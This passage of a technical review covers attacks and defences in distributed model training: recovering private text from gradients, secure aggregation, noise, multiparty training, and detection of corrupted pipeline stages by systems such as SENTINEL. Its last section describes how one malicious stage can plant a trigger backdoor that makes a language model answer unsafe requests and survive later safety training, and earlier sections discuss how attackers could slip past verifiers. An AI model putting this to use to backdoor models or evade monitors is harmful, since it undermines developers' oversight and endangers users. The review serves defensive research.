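The method recovered single images from four datasets, including photographs of faces, with few visible flaws. It also recovered sentences from BERT, an early language model, with a few wrong words. The tests favoured the attacker in some respects. All the models had random rather than trained weights, and Zhu and colleagues replaced parts of the image network with smoother ones because the search needs second derivatives.

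Larger batches make it harder to reconstruct the training data. They add unknown pixels but no more gradient values, and the average gradient is the same whatever order the examples come in. A batch of eight has 40,320 equally good orderings, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that these pull the search in different directions. They got better results by adjusting one example at a time, but larger batches still took more iterations and left more flaws in the recovered images. They also warn that any participant in a ring all-reduce could steal a neighbour's data. This seems too strong for the usual ring, in which a worker receives only one piece of its neighbour's own gradient and the later pieces are sums over several workers.

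### Recovering text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of d numbers called its embedding. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the first attacks on text borrowed the methods used for images and depended heavily on the starting guess. Later attacks alternated between adjusting embeddings and rearranging tokens, and used a second language model to score how natural the sentences looked.

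*DAGER* (2024) presents an attack based on linear algebra. A language model's attention layers multiply each token's vector by a weight matrix, and the gradient of that matrix is built from the same vectors. If embeddings had only three numbers, each would be a point in ordinary space, and the gradient from a two-token text would reveal the plane in which both tokens lie. The attacker could then go through the vocabulary and keep the tokens that lie in that plane. With three or more tokens, the gradient generally covers the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test. In a real model, the attack therefore requires the whole batch to have fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions.

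A small rounding error can move a genuine token off the plane. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a search. The search uses up to 15 layers at once to move a guessed embedding as close to the plane as possible, then picks the nearest real token. They tested the attack on 16-token passages with Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters. The scores are roughly the percentage of tokens recovered, regardless of order.

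| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The noise is a random amount that the client adds to every gradient value, and the column headings give its standard deviation. DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero with any noise. It also failed when the client stored gradients in a 16-bit format, a common way to save memory, while TIGER still scored 94.5 on batches of four. But TIGER assumes that the server knows the number of passages and the length of each.

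### Secure aggregation

These attacks start from one client's update. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the total of many updates without access to any individual one. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Let the numbers be 4 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C.

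| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 − 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | − 4 + 6 | 9 |
| C | 9 | + 2 − 6 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Real protocols draw the masks from a large range and let values wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so it reveals nothing by itself.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a version of secure aggregation for mobile phones. Two clients exchange public keys through the server and derive a secret seed that the server can't work out. Each then expands the seed into a mask with one value per model parameter, so neither has to transmit the full mask.

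Phones often drop out. If C disappears after the clients have agreed on their masks, the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. The server receives 7 and 9, which add up to 16 instead of 12. To allow for this, each client first splits the key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. A large enough group can rebuild the key, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key, and the server uses them to rebuild the key and subtract the leftover 4.

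This repair would expose C's value if C were merely slow. When C's masked value of 5 arrived, the server would already know the masks and could remove them by computing 5 − 2 + 6 = 9. Each client therefore adds a private mask of its own, which it also splits into shares. The surviving clients help the server rebuild the pairwise masks of clients that dropped out and the private masks of clients that finished, but they must never do both for the same client.

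A malicious server could try to get both by telling some clients that C had finished and others that it had dropped out. To prevent this, clients sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures before they release any shares. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that their protocol preserves privacy against both honest-but-curious and malicious servers, whichever clients drop out. Clients also need a reliable way to check that the public keys belong to real participants. Otherwise the server could invent every client but one and subtract the invented updates from the total to recover the real client's update. The proof covers only privacy, so a malicious server can still announce a false total.

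Secure aggregation adds a modest amount of traffic. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values per update, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase arises because the sum of 1,024 such values can take 26 bits, so every masked value must also take 26 bits, or 1.63 times its original size. Computation grows faster than traffic, because each pair of clients needs its own mask and 1,024 clients form 523,776 pairs. When a client drops out, the server must also recompute the masks that client shared with every remaining client.

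### What the total still reveals

The total of several language-model gradients has millions or billions of entries, so it can reveal more about its parts than a total of 21 reveals about three numbers. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered whole sentences from such a total. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It compares the models it receives before and after a round to work out the average update, then subtracts its own contribution, as the first worker could in the four-worker example. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attack needs only the total.

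The attacker first lists the tokens the other clients used. This is possible because, in many models, a token's row in the embedding table has a non-zero gradient only if the token appeared in the data. The attacker builds candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring those that fit the gradient of the model's output layer and read naturally. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and checks whether several of its tokens left matching traces of the same strength in the total. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes fainter traces easier to find, and repeats the process.

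One test used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and four clients with 32 sentences each. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on the first pass and 100 by the end, with no false ones. The sentences contained up to 2,048 tokens in total, but the model's embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so DAGER's plane test would not have worked. With 512 sentences, recovery fell to between 41% and 43%. With longer texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack reported were wrong, so the "100% precision" in the paper's abstract does not hold in every test. The full attack works only on models that run their attention and feed-forward parts in parallel. A reduced version was used on the more common sequential design, but it was less precise.

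### Clipping and noise

*Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (Allaart, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes security from privacy. Security is mainly cryptography that stops unauthorised people from reading data, while privacy limits what a model leaks about its training data. Secure aggregation hides the individual values 5, 7 and 9 but doesn't limit what their sum, 21, may reveal. Differential privacy does, by restricting how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

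The system first clips each update to a maximum size. With a limit of 8, the updates become 5, 7 and 8, and no client can change the total of 20 by more than 8. The system then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Noise with a standard deviation of 8 would be 40% of the total. With 3,000 similar clients, the total would be about 20,000 and the same noise would be 0.04% of it. The same level of privacy therefore reduces accuracy far less in a federation of phones than in one of ten hospitals.

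If the server adds the noise, clients have to trust it with the exact total. If each client adds the full amount, the noise in the total is 55 times as large with 3,000 clients. With secure aggregation, each client can instead add noise of only about 0.15, and the total receives the full 8. Noise of 0.15 would barely disguise a single update, but the masks hide it from the server. Some clients may drop out or skip the noise, so the others have to add a little extra.

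Clipping alone does not protect against reconstruction, because it multiplies the whole update by one number and leaves the ratios between gradients unchanged. For example, halving the gradients (1.0, 1.5) and 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.75) and 0.25, and dividing the first by the second still gives (2, 3). When Shrikanth and colleagues added clipping, their attack recovered the same 100 sentences as it had without clipping.

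Noise can stop an attack, but how much accuracy it sacrifices varies. Zhu and colleagues' image classifier reached 76.3% accuracy without noise. Noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered this to 73.3% and left the stolen images recognisable, while a variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to 45.3%. The loss was much smaller for the language model that Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned to answer questions, which lost little accuracy until the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01. They tested their attack only up to a standard deviation of 0.001, so a client might be able to stop it with noise between 0.001 and 0.01 and lose little accuracy.

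Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried prevented exact recovery. Later attacks may overcome this noise. The slightest noise also defeated DAGER, but TIGER then recovered text from equally noisy gradients. None of these experiments shows how well differential privacy works, because it requires noise that is large compared with the clipping limit. If a client clips its update to a length of 1, noise of 0.001 per parameter is far too little for a useful privacy guarantee.

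### Inspection against secrecy

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that Krum and most other robust rules need. If C sends 900 instead of 9, its masked value looks as random as before. The total of 912 shows that something is wrong but not who is responsible, and a smaller false value might go unnoticed. The server can't clip hidden updates either, so it has to rely on clients to clip their own, which a malicious client won't do. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys defences for integrity and for privacy, along with a few hybrids that attempt both.

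The server could run secure aggregation within small groups of clients and apply a robust rule to the group totals, as in bucketing. The robust rule works better with smaller groups, but smaller groups also hide each client among fewer others.

If each client proves that its update is within bounds, the clients can stay in one large group. Each client first sends a commitment to its update, which hides the update and prevents the client from changing it later. The client then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the update is at most, say, 10 without revealing it. It must also prove that the masked value it sends contains the same update. These proofs would stop C from sending 900, though it could still send 10 instead of 9.

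In effect, this is norm-bounding for hidden updates, and it is no better than ordinary norm-bounding at stopping fake clients or a backdoor that fits within the limit. The proofs also require a lot of computation and communication. A rule that compares clients with one another can't rely on proofs that each client makes only about its own update.

Several servers could instead inspect the updates jointly through multiparty computation, in which each server holds only fragments of the data that are meaningless on their own. They could run a rule like Krum on the fragments and reveal only the combined update. Protected hardware could do the same on a single machine if the clients trusted the hardware.

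### TrustDDL: training on secret shares

*TrustDDL* (Nikiel, Mirabi and Binnig, 2024) applies multiparty computation to the whole of training. Its framework has one trusted owner, who supplies the data and the model, and three computing parties run by different cloud companies. One of the three parties may be Byzantine. The owner wants them to train the model without reading the data or corrupting the result.

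The owner splits each secret number into two parts that add up to it, and does this three times with different random parts. A value of 9 might become 4 + 5, 12 − 3 and −6 + 15. The parties receive these parts:

| Split | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 − 3 | 12 | 12 | −3 |
| −6 + 15 | 15 | −6 | −6 |

No party has both parts of any split, but any two parties can rebuild the number together, so privacy depends on their not colluding.

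To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its parts of them. To multiply x by y, the parties also need the owner to give them parts of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. The parties reveal only x − a and y − b. If x is 3, y is 4, a is 1 and b is 2, they reveal 2 and 2. The product is c + 2b + 2a + 2 × 2 = 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 12, and each party can compute its own part of that sum. Comparing a hidden number with zero reveals a little more, because the parties learn its sign and can therefore tell which neurons are active for each image.

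Whenever the parties reveal a value, they check one another through redundant computation. Duplicate parts give two ways to rebuild the value from each of the three splits, for six results in all. If party 2 sends false parts, the two results that use only parts from parties 1 and 3 are still correct. Each party accepts the value given by the two results from different splits that agree most closely. Before exchanging parts, the parties exchange hashes, short fingerprints that commit them to what they will send, so a dishonest party can't wait to see the others' parts before choosing false ones.

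This catches random errors, but the published rule appears to fail if party 2 adds the same amount to all its parts. Suppose it adds 10, so that 5, 12 and −6 become 15, 22 and 4. The four results that involve party 2 are now all 19, and the other two are 9. Different splits agree perfectly on both answers, so the rule provides no basis for preferring 9. Nikiel and colleagues argue that a dishonest party could force such an agreement only if it knew the others' parts, but adding a constant requires no such knowledge. The parties could probably detect the change by comparing duplicates, since party 2's 22 doesn't match party 1's 12, and its 4 doesn't match party 3's −6.

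Nikiel and colleagues tested the system on MNIST with a network of about 99,000 weights. Over five passes through the data, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. They also measured the resources needed to train on one image and compared them with those of other systems, including Falcon, which can detect a malicious party but then has to stop.

| System | Assumed attacker | Time per image | Data sent per image |
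|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Honest-but-curious | 0.05 s | 1.8 MB |
| Falcon | Malicious | 0.08 s | 5.1 MB |
| TrustDDL | Honest-but-curious | 5.9 s | 56.0 MB |
| TrustDDL | Malicious | 8.5 s | 68.5 MB |

At 8.5 seconds per image, one pass through the 60,000 training images would take almost six days, although larger batches should be more efficient. TrustDDL was already more than 100 times slower than Falcon with an honest-but-curious attacker, so its ability to continue after an attack accounts for little of the difference.

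TrustDDL comes closer than most designs to the working definition of a defence framework because it has a stated threat model and protects the data, the weights and the intermediate results together. But the evaluation reports no test in which a party sent false parts. The prototype uses Ray for communication. If the three parties joined one Ray cluster, a malicious party could bypass the secret sharing and use Ray's scheduler to run code on the other two machines. A proper deployment would need a different channel.

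The design also avoids the hardest part of the conflict in federated learning, because a single trusted owner supplies all the data, but it has no defence against poisoned examples. The owner must stay involved throughout training to compute the final layer's probabilities, because the parties can't compute them on secret shares.

### Covert attacks on multiparty training

Most multiparty training systems are only passively secure, meaning they protect the data if every party follows the protocol. Their designers sometimes argue that an established company wouldn't risk its reputation by cheating. Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, show that a company could cheat with little risk of detection.

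In nearly all such protocols, a dishonest party can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication, even though it can't see the numbers. The shift of 10 in the TrustDDL example is a similar error. A weight gradient is the product of a backpropagated error and an input, so the party can add a fixed amount to the gradient and push the weights in a chosen direction.

The attacker finds a useful direction by training a similar model on its own data and computing the change that would plant a backdoor. In simple one-layer classifiers, the backdoors worked on more than 99.9% of marked examples from three datasets, and average accuracy fell by at most 2.3%. This method fails on neural networks because two networks can do the same task with very different weights. Jagielski and colleagues instead took over a single neuron in these networks and made it respond to the trigger. These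 backdoors were also highly successful, and accuracy fell by no more than 4%.

Other attacks target the data. A party can make the model memorise an example by enlarging that example's gradient and steering it towards a wrong class, and can then test whether a particular record was in the training data. On one dataset, the test identified 76% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records. Without the manipulation, it identified 3% at the same false-positive rate.

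A party can recover a whole image by exploiting the linear-layer calculation. It multiplies the gradient of one example in the final batch by 10,000, so the resulting update is much larger than the existing weights. Some of the first layer's weights then become a multiple of that example's input, and anyone who receives the finished model can read the image from them. The recovered pixels differed from the originals by an average of 1.7% of the brightness range in a one-layer model and 3.6% in a small neural network. The attack reduces the model's accuracy to the level of guessing, which makes it easy to notice, but only after the attacker has the image.

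Jagielski and colleagues used small models and a simulator that inserted errors into ordinary training, so they haven't shown the attacks on a running multiparty system. The algebra doesn't depend on the simulator, though. Protection against active cheating may not add very much running time. In the MNIST comparison, Falcon took 62% longer per image with protection against a malicious party than without it. Because Falcon stops when it detects cheating, it could prevent a hidden backdoor, but a dishonest party could also halt the training at any time.

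## Pipeline-parallel training: corrupted stages and how to catch them

Krum and the trimmed mean work by comparing updates from several workers. But in pipeline-parallel training, a worker in the middle receives numbers from a single predecessor and must continue the calculation, often without being able to tell whether they are right.

### How errors spread through a pipeline

Suppose three stages each do one step of arithmetic. Stage 1 multiplies its input by 3, stage 2 adds 4, and stage 3 doubles the result, so an input of 2 should become 6, then 10, then 20. If stage 2 sends −10 instead of 10, stage 3 returns −20. Stage 3 has worked correctly, but its output is wrong because its input was wrong, and anyone who inspected only that output might blame stage 3.

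The loss depends on the false output, so the gradients that return through the pipeline are wrong for every stage. A false gradient affects only the stages that the backward pass has yet to reach.

Lu and colleagues give several reasons why defences from federated learning don't fit pipeline-parallel training. Most organisers of decentralised training can afford only one pipeline, so no other worker is doing the same step. Extra pipelines would supply values to compare, but comparing them would be difficult because activations vary more with the training data than gradients do. Two honest workers at the same stage may produce quite different activations for a recipe and a legal contract, and the average would be wrong for both. The number of checks also grows with the number of stages. A federated server checks updates once per round, while a pipeline of 16 stages has 15 handovers to check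 in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass.

Secure aggregation doesn't carry over to pipelines either, because the next stage needs the actual activation, not a total. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position*, a revision of the 2023 preprint, that a pipeline can't fully achieve robustness, efficiency and accuracy together. They argue that protecting the model's convergence will always slow the system down.

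### Reversed signs and random noise

Both versions of the paper use the same simple attack. The organiser owns the training data and runs the first and last stages, so those stages are honest. Any stage in between may be malicious. In the forward attack, a malicious stage reverses the sign of every activation it sends, as stage 2 did in the example. In the backward attack, it replaces the gradient with random noise.

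Both attacks are untargeted. (One passage of the 2023 preprint swaps the terms "targeted" and "untargeted".)

For the preprint, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models on pipelines of six GPUs of different types. They varied the attack rate, the share of training iterations in which the attacker interferes. The table gives the perplexity of two of the models after training; lower is better.

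| Model and text | No attack | Forward attack, 30% | Forward attack, 70% | Backward attack, 30% | Backward attack, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters, WikiText | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT, 350 million, web text | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, WikiText | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, web text | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

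At the higher rate, the attacks usually ruined the model. At the lower rate, several attacked models did better than the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new text. They had switched off dropout, which reduces overfitting by disabling random neurons during training, and the attacks may have had a similar effect. The unattacked models are therefore a poor baseline for judging small amounts of damage, but they are adequate for large amounts, such as a rise from 41 to more than 3,500.

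### Checking by doing the work twice

In Lu and colleagues' defence, each stage keeps a copy of its predecessor's layers as well as its own. The predecessor sends both its input and its output, and the receiving stage repeats the calculation and compares its result with the output it received. In the example, stage 2 would send 6 and −10. Stage 3 would add 4 to 6, get 10 instead of −10, and raise an alert.

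An attacker could also lie about the input. If stage 2 reported receiving −14, then −10 would be the correct output. To prevent this, each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places ahead. Stage 3 therefore receives the actual input, 6, from stage 1 and can detect the false one. The backward pass uses the same checks in the opposite direction.

An alert doesn't identify the corrupted stage, which could be the one that raised the alert or either of the two before it. A trusted central server then begins to relay the messages, which narrows the possibilities to two neighbouring stages, and the pipeline skips both for that iteration. Large language models can usually tolerate the temporary loss of a few layers, and skipping avoids a complete restart. The idea of spare layers comes partly from Bamboo, a system that keeps a pipeline running when machines fail. Such failures forced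 Meta to restart the training of its OPT model more than 100 times.

With a forward attack in half of all iterations, the defence kept the smaller OPT model's perplexity on web text at 34.9, compared with 3,564 without the defence. This was also better than the unattacked model's 41.4, probably because skipping layers reduced overfitting. The experiment therefore shows that the defence prevents a collapse, but not how much skipping layers would reduce accuracy in a training run where overfitting was well controlled.

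*Position* describes the method as a "100% detection strategy". This is plausible if only one stage is malicious at a time and the copies agree exactly. Two malicious neighbours could defeat the check. If stage 2 sent a false value and stage 3 did not report it, stage 4 would find that stage 3 had processed its input correctly, and stage 2 would confirm that input. Exact agreement is also hard on volunteers' machines, since different GPU models can round numbers differently. A practical system would have to allow small discrepancies, which an attacker could exploit.

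Each stage must compute its predecessor's layers as well as its own, and needs memory for both. It also sends three activations forward instead of one. A network of volunteers would therefore get perhaps half as much training out of the same machines.

### How SENTINEL judges a message

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't repeat any work. It combines pipeline and data parallelism, so several workers hold copies of each stage and process different text. The system, also called SENTINEL, judges whether a worker's message looks normal for its stage. This takes less computation than checking whether the message is correct, but it is a weaker test.

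All messages between stages pass through verifier nodes, which the organiser runs. For each stage, a verifier keeps moving averages of the activations and gradients, calculated in the same way as worker momentum. In each update, the old average has a weight of 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, and the mean of the workers' latest values has the rest. Averaging over time is important. In a test where attackers sent old activations as new ones, comparing messages with the average from a single step flagged every attacker, but more than three-quarters of the flagged workers were honest.

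The verifier then measures how far each message lies from the moving average in four ways:

- the mean absolute difference between corresponding values
- the normalised Euclidean distance, a squared distance calculated after putting both lists on the same scale
- the sign flip ratio, which is the share of values whose sign differs from the average's
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the two sets of values after projecting them in random directions

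One measure may detect an attack that another misses. Suppose the average is (2, −1, 3). A worker that sends (−2, 1, −3) has a sign flip ratio of 1, the highest possible. A worker that sends (20, −10, 30), which is the average multiplied by 10, has a sign flip ratio of 0 and a normalised distance of 0, but its mean absolute difference is 18. The verifier therefore flags a message if any of the four distances is abnormal. In a test with many kinds of attack at once, the loss rose above 6 with each of three measures used alone, but stayed near its normal value of 3.8 with all four together.

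What counts as abnormal depends on recent history. The verifier takes the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles, the values below which a quarter, half and three-quarters of them fall. If the quartiles are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the limits are

q₂ ± k × (q₃ − q₁)

With quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k = 1.5, the margin is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the verifier flags distances below 0.7 or above 1.3. The lower limit is useful because a worker that does no work may send something unusually close to the average. The verifier also adjusts k, widening the limits if too many past distances would have fallen outside them and narrowing them if almost none would.

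A false activation can make honest workers in later stages look malicious, as it did with stage 3 in the arithmetic example. So when a verifier flags a message, it also alerts the later verifiers that the batch is tainted. Those verifiers then don't flag their own workers for that batch or add the tainted values to their averages. In the backward pass, the affected workers receive the average gradient instead of the one computed from the tainted batch. Training continues, and the attacker gets no obvious sign of detection.

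The verifier bans a worker after five violations, but removes one violation from its count after 100 consecutive clean steps, so occasional mistakes don't lead to a ban. It immediately bans a worker whose distance is 100 times beyond the threshold. If more than half the workers at a stage look abnormal at the same time, the verifier treats this as a change in the training data or the model and clears them all.

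### Which attacks it caught

The main experiment trained a language model of about 0.6 billion parameters, based on Meta's Llama 3 design, for 5,000 steps. The model was split into 16 stages with eight workers each, or 128 workers in all. At each stage open to attack, two of the eight workers were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers started attacking at the same time.

Dolatabadi and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the system flagged. In one test, precision was 84.6% and recall was 91.7%, giving an F1 score of 88.0%. These figures are consistent with a system that caught 22 of 24 attackers and wrongly banned four honest workers.

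The table gives a selection of results on C4, a large collection of web pages. The loss without any attack was 3.82.

| What attackers sent | F1 score | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations with all signs reversed | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with added noise | 88.0% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
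| Gradients of zero | 100% | 3.83 | 3.94 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced by "invisible" noise | 88.4% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL was very effective against the most destructive attacks. In one, a few workers sending zeros raised the loss to 11.76 in undefended training, about the loss of a model that treats every token in its vocabulary as equally likely. The same attack had no visible effect when SENTINEL was running. In most attacks on activations, SENTINEL banned the attackers after six or seven steps on average, close to the minimum of five violations needed for a ban.

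SENTINEL did not detect reversed gradients at all, probably because gradients vary around an average close to zero. Suppose the average for one value in the message is 0.1 and an honest worker's gradient is −2, so its distance from the average is 2.1. If the worker sends 2 instead, the distance is 1.9, which looks just as normal. Activations have more stable averages, so a reversed sign stands out. The near-zero average of gradients may also explain why SENTINEL detects gradients of zero, since their distance from the average is below the lower limit.

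Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do negligible damage. Some do, but one missed attack raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, which means perplexity rose from about 46 to 54. On another dataset, FineWeb, the same attack raised the loss by roughly 0.15 to 0.17. In the same study, using a model with 4 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion lowered the FineWeb loss by about that much. The larger model had far too little training to show its full advantage, but an organiser paying for the computation would probably not consider such an increase negligible.

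The paper reports F1 scores consistently above 90% in its introduction but above 85% in its conclusion. Neither figure holds for all the results in the tables. Of 24 attacks tested separately on C4, F1 was above 90% for 16, between 85% and 90% for four, and zero for the other four. When workers used different attacks at the same time, F1 for the main model was between 86.7% and 89.5% on three datasets. The loss in these mixed tests stayed within about 0.01 of normal, which is arguably a better result than the F1 scores suggest.

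The "invisible" noise attack is a less demanding test than its name implies. Dolatabadi and colleagues based it on *A Little Is Enough*, which pushed in the same direction every round. Their version multiplies the shift by fresh random noise each round, so much of its effect should cancel out.

The SENTINEL experiments included attackers that know how the defence works, keep their own moving average and drift steadily towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them, but without a defence this attack raised the loss to almost 7.8, so it was far from subtle. A patient attacker would try a much smaller drift and might gradually widen the accepted range, since the verifier sets its limits from messages it has already accepted.

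Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a proof that undetected attackers can move training only a limited distance from a good solution, but its central step appears to have a gap. They show that a sufficiently small change to a message always escapes detection, then treat this size as the largest change that can escape. The reversed gradient is a counterexample, because it changes the message by 4, from −2 to 2, but changes the message's distance from the average by only 0.2. The claim that missed attacks are harmless therefore rests on the experiments.

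### Larger models and separate machines

The largest model had about 4 billion parameters and ran on 176 workers in 22 stages. Three of every eight workers at the stages under attack were malicious and sent various false activations. SENTINEL found 68.6% of the attackers, with an F1 score of 79.6%. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 in a clean run.

The result was less convincing for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. When attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, recall was 100% but precision was only 37.5%. Three-eighths of the workers were malicious, so flagging every worker would have given the same scores. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this setting needs fewer false positives and say they did little tuning for it. An organiser training a new model would have to do that tuning without knowing which workers were malicious.

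The defence still worked in longer training. After 30,000 steps, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's loss was within about 0.01 of the clean loss on all three datasets. Half the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time.

These workers were mostly simulated. One to three machines with eight GPUs each simulated 64 to 256 workers, and the 4-billion-parameter run used eight GPUs for its 176 workers. This is reasonable for testing a detection rule, but it leaves out slow connections, machines that drop out and owners who lie about their hardware.

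One experiment used 128 separate rented machines and ran on SWARM, an existing system for training over the internet. In SWARM, coordinating computers called trainer nodes send each small batch to any free worker at the next stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues turned 32 trainer nodes into verifiers and compressed the messages by 96%, as a slow internet connection might require. SENTINEL banned no honest workers. It detected 75% of the attackers when they falsified only gradients and 66.7% when they also falsified activations. Training continued in both cases, while the undefended runs failed. The test was limited to 2,500 steps because the machines were expensive.

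SWARM's flexible routing also means that, unlike in a fixed grid of workers, every trainer node may eventually use the same malicious worker. If that worker goes unnoticed, it can corrupt every trainer node's moving averages, and the trainer nodes may then start to flag the honest workers at that stage. Trainer nodes share their lists of violations, which helps them ban a worker quickly but could also spread a false accusation.

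### What SENTINEL takes for granted

The organiser must be able to trust SENTINEL's verifiers, because they receive every activation and can change or block any message. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer node costs about $0.15 an hour to rent, against $1.21 for a worker with a GPU, so an organiser could afford to run them all. This is a sensible use of a small amount of trusted hardware, but an attacker who breaks into the verifiers controls the training, and a network with no central operator would need a different solution.

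The first stage and the last two must also be honest. They handle the training text and compute the loss, so an attacker there could corrupt the data or the labels before any verifier had something to compare. In the 16-stage model, these three stages have eight workers each, so 24 GPU workers must be trusted, almost a fifth of the total. This assumption is common in the field, and Lu and colleagues make a similar one, but it reduces the savings from using strangers' machines.

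Training has to run for a while with only honest workers before the checks begin, so that the averages and limits can settle. This warm-up lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the main experiment. With a shorter one, the system flagged many honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that organisers usually start a run on their own machines anyway, for example by training a 40-layer model on 40 trusted workers before adding 280 volunteers. A 1,000-step warm-up would be a small part of a run of several hundred thousand steps, but fine-tuning may finish before the warm-up does.

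Finally, honest workers must outnumber malicious ones at every stage. If the organiser assigns workers at random, Dolatabadi and colleagues guarantee an honest majority everywhere, except with probability ε, as long as the number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. For the main experiment, p is 16 and d is 8. With ε = 5%, the formula gives about −13, so it guarantees nothing even for a single attacker. With 16 workers per stage it allows about 19 attackers among 256, and with 100 per stage about 528 among 1,600.

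The formula is cautious, but a direct calculation also shows a high risk. If each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious, a stage with eight workers has about an 11% chance of containing four or more attackers. Across 16 stages, the chance that at least one lacks an honest majority is about 86%. The experiments avoided this by placing exactly two attackers at each stage. A real network would need many more workers per stage or some control over who joins, especially if one person can register many workers.

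Attackers who coordinate are harder to catch even when they are a minority. SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers attacked together, but beyond that it flagged many more honest workers.

The design also covers only the messages between stages. Workers that share a stage still have to average their parameter updates, and SENTINEL doesn't check whether they report these honestly. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined it with Krum and with Bulyan to show that the defences can run together. The F1 scores were 86.6% with Krum and 82.9% with Bulyan, and the loss rose by about 0.05 compared with plain averaging. However, the attackers falsified only activations and the gradients returned for them, so the test doesn't show whether the combined defences can stop an attacker who also falsifies parameter updates.

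### A backdoor from one stage

All the attacks described so far damage the model's general performance, so an organiser would eventually notice the serious ones from the loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on post-training, which adapts an existing model to a purpose or a style of behaviour. The attacker controls one intermediate stage and wants the finished model to answer dangerous requests only when they contain a secret trigger.

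The attacker never handles the training text or the model's answers, so it can't poison them as it could in some other networks. But it knows the public model from which training starts, so it can work out in advance, on its own computer, how its few layers would have to change to produce the hidden behaviour. During the shared training, it gradually blends that change into its layers while also doing its assigned work. Changing one quarter of the model is enough to create the backdoor.

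Ersoy and colleagues tested this on a Llama model of about one billion parameters, divided into four stages, with the attacker at the second. The other stages were learning to answer questions about finance. The validation loss was almost the same as in a clean run. According to an automatic safety classifier, the finished model complied with 94% of unsafe requests that contained the trigger. The baseline is the 20% that a cleanly trained model answered, since fine-tuning on finance had already weakened its safety training a little.

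The backdoor still worked on just over 60% of unsafe requests after the organiser gave the finished model another round of safety training, as many developers would. The safety training removed the backdoor if the attacker had made the whole change at once at the start. The gradual method was less conspicuous and its effect lasted longer, perhaps because the rest of the model had more time to adapt to the altered layers.

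The 60% figure comes from one small model and one fairly gentle form of safety training, with a learning rate a tenth of that used for fine-tuning. Stronger or longer training might remove more of the backdoor. But this safety training should have been well suited to the task, because it drew on the same collection of dangerous requests as the attacker, paired with safe answers. The attacker also has to know which layers it will receive, though Ersoy and colleagues note that it could prepare a version for every stage.

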